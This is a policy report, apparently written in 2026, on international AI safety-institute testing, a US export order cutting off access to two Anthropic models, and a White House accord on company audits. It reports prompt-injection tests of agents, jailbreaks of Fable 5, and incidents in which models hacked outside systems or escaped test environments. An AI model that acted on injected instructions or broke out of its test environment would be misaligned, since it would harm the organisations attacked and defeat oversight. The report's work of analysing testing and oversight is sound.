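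Singapore led the first of two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real damage. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent read contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group of tasks was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting messages from a file that also contained a password.

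*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the human reviewers' pass rates and how often two AI judges disagreed with those reviewers. The judges' averages come from a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, also titled *International joint testing exercise*.

| Measure | Lowest language | Average | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, agent A | 33% | 46% | 57% |
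| Pass rate, agent B | 14% | 23% | 35% |
| Disagreement with humans, judge C | 15% | 23% | 36% |
| Disagreement with humans, judge D | 23% | 28% | 41% |

In the best combinations of agent and type of risk, pass rates reached 60 to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier tests of conversation. This may mean that models are less safe as agents, but Seah and colleagues caution that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data. The scoring also differed. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused to do it or could not work the tools, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English failed because of execution errors, so some of the drop reflects trouble using tools rather than unsafe behaviour.

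An agent can also look safe because it is bad at carrying out harmful tasks. Agent B did better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. Canada's reviewers concluded that it was worse at following harmful instructions in Farsi, and they expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improve. France's reviewers recommended reporting each kind of task separately, because a single overall pass rate combines refusing to help a criminal with helping an honest user.

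The judges were usually too lenient. When an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, human reviewers failed it for having started, but some judges passed it because it had not finished. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans.

In the second strand, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two other models on hacking exercises from two benchmarks, Intercode and the harder Cybench. They varied the prompts, the tools, the amount of text an agent could process and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one set of runs, model E solved about 68% of the Intercode tasks and 11% of the Cybench tasks. It ran out of its text allowance on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the allowance barely helped because the model mostly used the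 extra text to repeat itself.

Faults in the tests distorted the comparison between the two models. A keyword search found signs of a broken test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of model F's failures and 13% of model E's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. The report's statistical analysis found that higher temperatures reduced model E's performance and not model F's, but its list of key findings and the British summary swap the two models.

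Seah and colleagues state that their main focus was methods rather than test results. They kept the models anonymous, and each language had only 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. This makes the results unsuitable for ranking models. They are also unsuitable for judging how safe agents are today, because the models tested are now well over a year old.

### When two institutes disagree

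Suppose two institutes each run 100 tasks on the same model, and one finds a pass rate of 40% and the other 50%. Some of the gap may be luck, because each institute would have gotten a slightly different score with a different 100 tasks. The standard error of the difference measures how large a gap luck typically produces. Here it is the square root of (0.4 × 0.6)/100 + (0.5 × 0.5)/100, or 7 percentage points. The 10-point gap is only about 1.4 times as large. If the model's true pass rate were the same in both tests, luck would still produce a gap of 10 points or more about 15% of the time.

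With 200 tasks each, the standard error would fall to about 5 points, and such a gap would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The institutes could then be fairly confident that the gap was not due to chance, but they would not know whether the model caused it.

Suppose the first institute uses human graders, who pass 40 of the 100 responses and fail 60. The second uses an AI judge that wrongly passes ten of those 60, which raises the score to 50%. This judge disagrees with humans on 10% of responses, a lower rate than either judge averaged in the agent exercise. Running more tasks would make the problem worse. With 10,000 tasks each, the standard error of the difference would be 0.7 points, and the institutes would be almost certain of a difference that came entirely from the grading.

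Prompts and tools can have effects just as large. The wording of instructions and the use of step-by-step reasoning accounted for most or all of a gap of more than 9 points on SQuAD2.0, and a missing file can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. If both institutes run the same tasks and keep full logs, they can examine each response on which they differ. The three institutes in the pilot found their problem with GSM8K this way, and could not have found it from two published percentages alone.

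### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should decide what to measure before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts. They should choose whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly. They should also report each evaluation separately, estimate the uncertainty, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures.

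The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- what information to share
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it

The points of agreement are sensible, and the pilot shows that even good teams need them. But they do not cover what score should count as dangerous or how a government should respond to such a score.

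In July 2026 the Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that testers always grade responses in the same way but allows them to vary the prompts to see the best a model can do. Testers should check AI judges against human graders on a sample of responses. To avoid tuning a test to the tasks used for its final score, they should typically refine the set-up on 70 to 80% of the tasks and keep the other 20 to 30% for scoring. This would leave the two institutes in the example with about 25 of their 100 tasks for the final score, and the standard error would double to 14 points. The guidance describes these percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks matters more.

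The guidance covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, most questions specific to agents, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. The omitted tests are the most informative about misuse and loss of control. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention next, but does not mention a fourth joint exercise.

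### Models that only some institutes can see

Open-weight models are convenient for joint exercises because every institute can download them without asking permission. Every model the Network has named in its exercises was open-weight, and none of its reports describes a joint test of an unreleased model. Public benchmarks are convenient for the same reason, but a developer may have trained its model on the questions, which would inflate its scores.

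A test is most useful before release, when the developer can still change the model or hold it back. Some institutes test unreleased models, but each makes its own arrangements with developers. The American center has agreements with developers, and Canada's institute has a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian developer Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. If such an arrangement requires confidentiality, the institute needs the developer's permission before it can tell other institutes what it found. An American export order could block this sharing even if the developer agreed to it.

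Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the two institutes should freely share testing standards, software and definitions of an AI incident with the Network, and decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and results for models already on the market. In Thurnherr's view, they should not, by default, give the Network access to unreleased models or the results of testing them. Developers might stop cooperating if their secrets spread too widely, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. The institutes could still share some of what they withhold from the Network with a trusted ally.

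As Thurnherr recognises, this argument would be weaker if the institutes could compel developers to cooperate. Thurnherr would also withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers. Under that rule, even if the American institute had known about OpenAI's alert of June 27, 2026, it would probably not have passed the details to the other members. To reduce this drawback, an institute could ask each developer to agree in advance to let it send named members a short warning, without the model or the full results.

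Canada's institute recommends openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian government department ISED published in July 2026. The public, trusted governments and developers would receive different levels of detail. Testers would withhold jailbreak methods from the public but could send them securely to institutes in the Network. These are one member's recommendations, and the Network as a whole had left open the question of what to share five months earlier.

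### Unequal members, and China outside

Singapore ran the main tests in the second exercise and in the fraud strand of the third, while most other members translated prompts and reviewed responses in one to three languages. Only three members ran the hacking tests. Dividing the work this way was efficient, but a member that only reviews transcripts does not learn how to run an evaluation and has to trust the set-up another institute chose.

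Smaller institutes can still contribute knowledge of local languages and services that larger ones in London or Washington lack and could not easily buy. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, some involving the mobile payment service M-Pesa. Singapore replaced M-Pesa with an Indian equivalent for the Hindi version. Native speakers also caught errors that the AI judges missed.

China attended the Bletchley summit but was not a founding member of the Network, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* reported, and it was still not a member in July 2026. The Network has tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese institute taking part. Members can download and test China's open-weight models, but they cannot compare results with Chinese government testers or learn from them about unreleased models. American officials who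 see the Network partly as a way to counter authoritarian influence are unlikely to invite China. However, the Network's guidance and much of its testing software are public, so Chinese testers could use the same methods without joining.

### Cooperation when politics fails

BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers at a 2026 meeting in Ottawa worried that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. Yet the Network still had all ten of its original members in July 2026, despite a change of government in Washington. The United States hosted the San Diego meeting, and the US and British institutes wrote a paper together on how to analyse test logs.

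Technical work is easier to continue because governments can agree on how to measure a model without agreeing on how to regulate it. Each government also benefits directly from joint testing. Singapore found a fault in its own test because two other institutes had run the same one, and it would have wanted to fix that fault regardless of its view of American policy. Engineers who debug code together also learn whom to contact at other institutes in an emergency.

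The cooperation has lasted partly because it requires so little of its members. The founding statement included understanding risks and suggesting solutions, but the Network now concentrates on measurement, and the United States was not listed as a participant in the most demanding exercise. Shared methods would still be valuable if governments later wanted common limits, since a limit is of little use when institutes measure the same model differently. But institutes also need access to models, and for the most capable American ones, that depends on the developers and the US government.

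## The US order that cut off access to two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the order after 18 days, but by then foreign governments had seen that the US government could cut off their testers without warning. In September, Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly missed the chance to test several new American models before release.

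### What the order required

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only through Project Glasswing, a programme for a small group of trusted organisations to find and repair security flaws in software.

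The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which required a licence to send either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". Under the export regulations, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and the term includes foreign companies and governments. The order therefore covered even a French engineer in California on a work visa, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees.

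The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and took effect immediately. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows a user's approximate location but not their nationality. The only sure way to comply that evening was to switch the models off for everyone.

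Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Between 2009 and 2014 it had advised three times that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its parameters. The government might reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers. But one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that covers every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

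### The stated danger

The letter did not describe the danger. Anthropic learned that the government was worried about a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. A thorough jailbreak of Fable 5 would give the public something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting such vulnerabilities.

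Anthropic considers Amazon's jailbreak minor. When the company gave the same work to weaker models, many of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from China.

Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's handling of the concerns for the export controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The company had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

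On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI, the American testing institute, as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after Anthropic improved them, but they may have reached this view only after the order. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law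 did not require them to.

### How access returned

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove, the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on both models ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

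In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the US government, but no other government, earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick warnings of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. Such a scale could help governments decide when to act, although companies that sell models have a reason to set a high threshold.

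Some foreign organisations did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the legal order ended. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access for its domestic and international partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported in July that lists of partners with access would need government approval from then on, though a White House official said that companies took part voluntarily. OpenAI had limited a release in June after the administration asked it to, without any order. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the department had tools to restrict models whose developers did not cooperate.

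### What other governments knew and did

Aerdts, the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament on August 31 that the government had no warning of the cut-off (Aerdts, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, 2026). Aerdts acknowledged that no European model was comparable to Fable or Mythos, but judged the direct effect on Dutch competitiveness to be small because companies had enough good alternatives. Aerdts added that other models can find many of the same software flaws, though companies without access to the best models may eventually fall behind. The cabinet would discuss its plans for handling another cut-off with parliament only in confidence.

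Four days after the order, Klos and Dassen (2026) proposed in *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen* that parliament ask the government to take the lead, with European partners, in creating the conditions for leading frontier models, including computing power, research and talent. They argued that access to AI must not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. The motion does not mention testing, but by August the cabinet was studying whether to set up an independent safety institute on the British model.

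Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The European Commission warned that any restrictions should not discriminate. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe a trusted partner and "not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). She raised the matter with the administration on a visit to Washington later that month.

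### Which testers lost access

Britain's institute had tested Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, in April. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Before Fable 5 launched, the British institute, the US government and several private testers that Anthropic did not name spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards.

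On June 9, a member of the British government's testing team announced that the team had made a jailbreak for Fable 5 within a few hours that drew harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes also worked on tasks with several steps. Three days after the announcement, Washington cut off foreigners' access over a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) found no clear link between the jailbreak and the order.

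There is no public record of whether the British institute or the private testers kept their access during the 18 days. The letter made no exception for them and Britain's request had failed, so the institute probably lost access, unless Anthropic got a licence that was never announced. The institute had access by July, when it suffered a security incident while testing Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the incident.

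The evidence is clearer for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. In early June it became the first EU body with access to a Mythos model, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the order cut off ENISA's access. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks.

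By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, but ENISA did not have it. The British institute had not received the model before its release on September 1, although comparable American organisations had. Anthropic gave no public explanation. OpenAI, however, had let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. An official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The companies had already released the models on September 22, so even a short wait meant the British tests could not influence the release. By October 11 the administration had reportedly withdrawn the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).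 The British institute still has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

### Keeping a model from attackers and from defenders

The American security argument is serious. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is valuable to a hostile intelligence service, which could easily reach it through an account in an allied country. Each extra tester makes a leak more likely, and tests can go wrong, as the British institute's did in July. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute says some in Washington may also see a network of foreign institutes with early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

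Allied governments reply that they need the same ability for defence. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. A safer browser helps users everywhere, but no American company will repair the software that a Dutch water board wrote for itself. Allies also object to depending on decisions they cannot influence or appeal. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis warns against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. That seems right, since Americans lost access too, but allies lose the use of a model even when an order is not aimed at them.

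Restricting a model also works only for a while. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models were about as good at cyberattacks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. The restriction is worth having if defenders use those months to repair their systems. If the gap is six months, an ally that gets the model after one month has five months to find and fix flaws before attackers can use a similar model, while an ally that has to wait all six months gets no head start. Even officials who care only about security therefore have a strong reason to give trusted allies early access.

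### Domestic models, secure sites and access agreements

European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) demands that governments triple public investment in European models. The Forum represents more than 3,000 AI companies, many of which would presumably benefit from the money. A strong European model would give defenders a tool that the US government could not cut off. But Aerdts cites a 2025 estimate that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 80%. The Dutch cabinet calls the need urgent but wants private investors to pay for the largest new computing centres. Even if Europe caught up, it would have to test American models, because they could harm Europeans whether or not Europeans used them.

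Secure testing sites could meet some of the American concerns. Vetted foreign testers would work on monitored machines, perhaps inside the United States, and take out only approved findings. These testers would still have lost access in June, because the order applied to foreigners wherever they were, so they would need an exemption in advance. They might also hesitate to bring their governments' secret knowledge of threats to a site where another government could watch them work. A site would help with testing much more than with defence, since a hospital network, for example, needs to run the model on its own software for months.

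The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic is little use when US law forbids the company to honour it. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026), but neither government can guarantee the other access to American models.

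An agreement with Washington would do the most good soonest. Lutnick's list of June 26 shows that the department can exempt named organisations and their foreign staff within two weeks, and it could add allied institutes before the next emergency. The president's executive order of June 2 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. American testers could take the first half of that period and allied testers the second, which would preserve the American review and give the allies access before the model goes on sale. The agreement would also need a notice period, because the commerce secretary can change the list at any time.

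## The White House Accord

The June export order showed that the US government could shut off a model overnight. With the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, it asked developers for a promise instead. Donald Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. Each company promised to monitor its own models and to have an outsider check that the monitoring works. The accord has no penalties or enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

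### Signatories and layers

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI the same day Sam Altman presented new products at the company's developer conference. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer.

The White House Accord is the same document that some reports call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives this as the title of the signed text, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the same six companies under that title. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures.

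Each company agreed to four layers of "controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
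- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies will also meet regularly to update safety standards, though the accord cannot protect those meetings from antitrust law.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the clause about hacking to a run of earlier accidents: four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and incidents at Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments.

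### How the layers would have fared in June and July

The Hugging Face break-in is a fair test of the accord because it is the kind of accident the signatories had in mind. The accord's hacking clause would have covered the break-in. Unlike the reporting duty in the AI Kill Switch Act, the clause has no stated exception for models under test.

But OpenAI already had a control that worked. Its security tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff did not stop the test in response. An auditor who asked only whether detection was "operating as intended" might have passed OpenAI that day. The internal team would have had a better chance of helping, since its job includes making sure problems get fixed, but only if somebody told it about them. OpenAI's staff had failed to tell the company's incident-response leaders.

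On the day of the signing, as Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have helped if those warnings had reached it directly. But OpenAI has had a board safety committee since 2024, and its authority to delay a release was of little use here because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved.

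### What "morally binding" can mean

Nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord, and no agency is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken it. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored its promise would risk only losing customers, disillusioning its staff and damaging its relations with the White House.

Bad relations with the White House may harm a company most, since the administration can restrict the company's models. But the administration had this power before the accord and can use it as it likes. It could punish companies it dislikes for small lapses while overlooking large ones by companies it favours. This is plausible, since Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman".

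Existing law might also make the promise partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits companies from deceiving customers, and the commission has for years brought cases against companies that broke their published privacy promises. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that is following up on the accord. A company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned would be taking a legal risk, and a larger one if it told investors the same thing. But the commission would need to point to a specific promise, and it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

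Moral pressure works only if people find out about a breach. Under the accord, the auditor and the internal team report to the board committee, and the company does not have to publish their reports or send them to the government. The accord states the hope that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but the public may learn only that an audit took place.

### The December deadlines

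The accord had no dates. On December 3, officials from the task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the six companies and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. All were still in the future when the White House announced them.

| Layer | What companies agreed to on December 3 | What remains undefined |
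|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan by December 31; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| Internal team | Form it by December 31 | Whether it can halt a test, a training run or a release |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by December 31 | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, who reads the report, and when the work must be finished |
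| Board committee | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance | What it must do if the company leaves a problem unfixed |

Oddly, companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor who starts in early January could wait for the standards or help write them, but helping would mean later checking its own advice. The standards will also be "internal", according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If each company writes its own, one with low standards can get a clean report, and one that behaves better may get a worse report because its standards are higher.

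Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a similar gap in the third layer. The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai would have auditors disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods, report what the audit left out and submit to outside quality review. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from demand for accredited ones, but the gap is real, because a developer could keep its promise with an audit below even AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale Brundage and colleagues proposed.

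It is also unclear what kind of expert should do the work. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence, and argues that the job needs both. One new product tries to combine them by pairing SOC 2, accountants' standard examination of a company's data controls, with a certification for AI agents that includes new tests every quarter. Quarterly tests are frequent by the standards of accountancy, but Brundage and colleagues warned that findings about frontier AI can go out of date within weeks. Krywko makes the broader point in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

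The accord gives no outsider the power to stop a release. An auditor can report a problem to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes it, but the company can decide what counts as fixed. The committee's independence depends on who chooses the directors. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its board.

### Voluntary testing by the government

None of the four layers involves government testers, who work under a separate voluntary arrangement. The American testing institute, best known as CAISI, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Trump's executive order of June 2 invited developers to submit models before release, but developers still decide what to do about the test results.

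The institute tests what a model can do, while the accord's auditors will check how well a company monitors its models. Auditors would judge a company's controls better after seeing the institute's results, because controls that are adequate for a weak model may be inadequate for one that can break into a bank's computer systems. The accord does not require companies to share those results with their auditors.

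In a September 9 letter, a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to publish the secret framework behind the June order and develop it openly. Because the framework is secret, it is hard to know what a developer has agreed to when it volunteers, or what happens if the institute finds something alarming.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a new Department of Energy testing programme. They would have had to hand over information on request, including a model's code and parameters. They could not have deployed a system without complying, and violations would have carried penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill has not become law. The administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of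 regulating them, and the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### What company leaders want from the law

The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and that they would carry them out whether or not the law required it. They do not agree on how much further to go. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". He seemed to regard the matter as settled.

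Microsoft, which had not signed the accord, went further in December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for a law requiring government tests of the most advanced models before release. Companies would continue their own evaluations, qualified outsiders would assess the models independently, and the government would test for the gravest risks, using secret information that the others lack. Officials would build on methods the industry already uses but keep authority over the requirements. Microsoft also wants a debate about banning the most dangerous capabilities. It has a stake in the details, since a rule for "frontier-defining" models would burden the leading companies most, and Microsoft may not be one of them.

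Amodei's November proposal would let the government intervene earlier, during training and internal use. This matters because models can do harm before anyone decides to release them. A test before release would not have covered the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face, while a law on training and internal use might have. But a finished model is much easier to test, and officials who block a training run have to rely on a forecast of what the model would do.

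Either law would need a larger testing institute. If Congress made tests compulsory without increasing the institute's funding, developers would have to wait for tests, or the institute would have to approve models with little scrutiny. Microsoft therefore asks governments to invest in staff, secure facilities and the science of testing.

Companies' support for regulation can also fade. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

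### Whether the promise would survive a costly problem

The accord's defenders can point to its speed and flexibility. The White House had six signatures 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and the first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing. Congress rarely moves that fast, and the Senate bill had made no comparable progress in a year. Nobody yet knows how best to audit a company for loss of control, and a statute that fixed the method in 2026 would probably be out of date in 2027. The companies can revise their standards at the next meeting, and they know their own systems best. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, although it leaves other questions open.

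These are good reasons to start with a promise but weaker reasons to rely on promises alone, because a law can set a duty and leave the methods to an agency that updates them, as Microsoft proposes. A company can also abandon a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

Suppose a company's reputation for keeping the accord is worth $500 million to it, and every week it holds back a finished model costs it $100 million. (These figures are invented.) If an auditor finds a problem that takes four weeks to fix, the company loses $400 million by waiting and would lose $500 million by releasing the model anyway, so it waits. If the problem takes eight weeks to fix, waiting would cost $800 million, so the company does better to release. It will wait at most five weeks, so it would break the accord over the problems that take longest to fix, which may well be the worst ones.

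This assumes that the breach would become public. If the chance of that is only one in four, the company expects to lose $125 million of reputation and will wait at most about nine days. Adding a $400 million fine, with the same chance of discovery, extends this to about 16 days. Publishing the audits without a fine brings it back to five weeks, and doing both extends it to nine. On these figures, publication has more effect than a fine alone, and the White House could ask the signatories for it without waiting for Congress.

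The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the Senate bill. At the minimum penalty of $1 million a day, an eight-week violation would cost the company $56 million, far less than the $800 million it would save by not waiting. The bill would have to rely mainly on the ban on deployment, and courts would have to be ready to enforce it.

Companies are not motivated only by money. Anthropic delayed its next model, which the accord did not require, and some executives clearly believe in what they signed. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also recently done less than they promised, without breaking a law or paying a fine. OpenAI's agreements with evaluators fell short of Altman's pledge, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 before the British institute could test it.

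### What the accord offers people abroad

The signatories said they wanted a positive future for "the American people and the world". People outside the United States would benefit if the accord works, because the companies sell largely the same models everywhere and a model that escapes from a test can attack a server in any country. One incident OpenAI has disclosed involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

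The accord gives Australians no way to find out whether it is working. Their government does not receive the auditors' reports, and signatories do not have to warn it about problems. Auditors do not have to test the controls in any language but English, although the International Network found that safeguards were usually weaker in other languages. The accord also leaves out every developer outside the United States, including those in China. The American administration rejected global governance of AI in February, in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), so it is unlikely to invite other governments to supervise its accord. Microsoft, by contrast, wants countries to align their frontier testing and prepare together for severe incidents that cross borders.

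Foreign governments have some influence as customers. Australia could require any AI company that wants a government contract to provide its auditor's full report in confidence and to tell officials within days about any incident that affects Australian systems. OpenAI could refuse, but it would lose the contract. A small country cannot offer much business, and after June it may worry about provoking Washington. Several countries making the same demand together would be harder to refuse, and they would not need American permission to make it.

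## Reporting and audit laws in the European Union and US states

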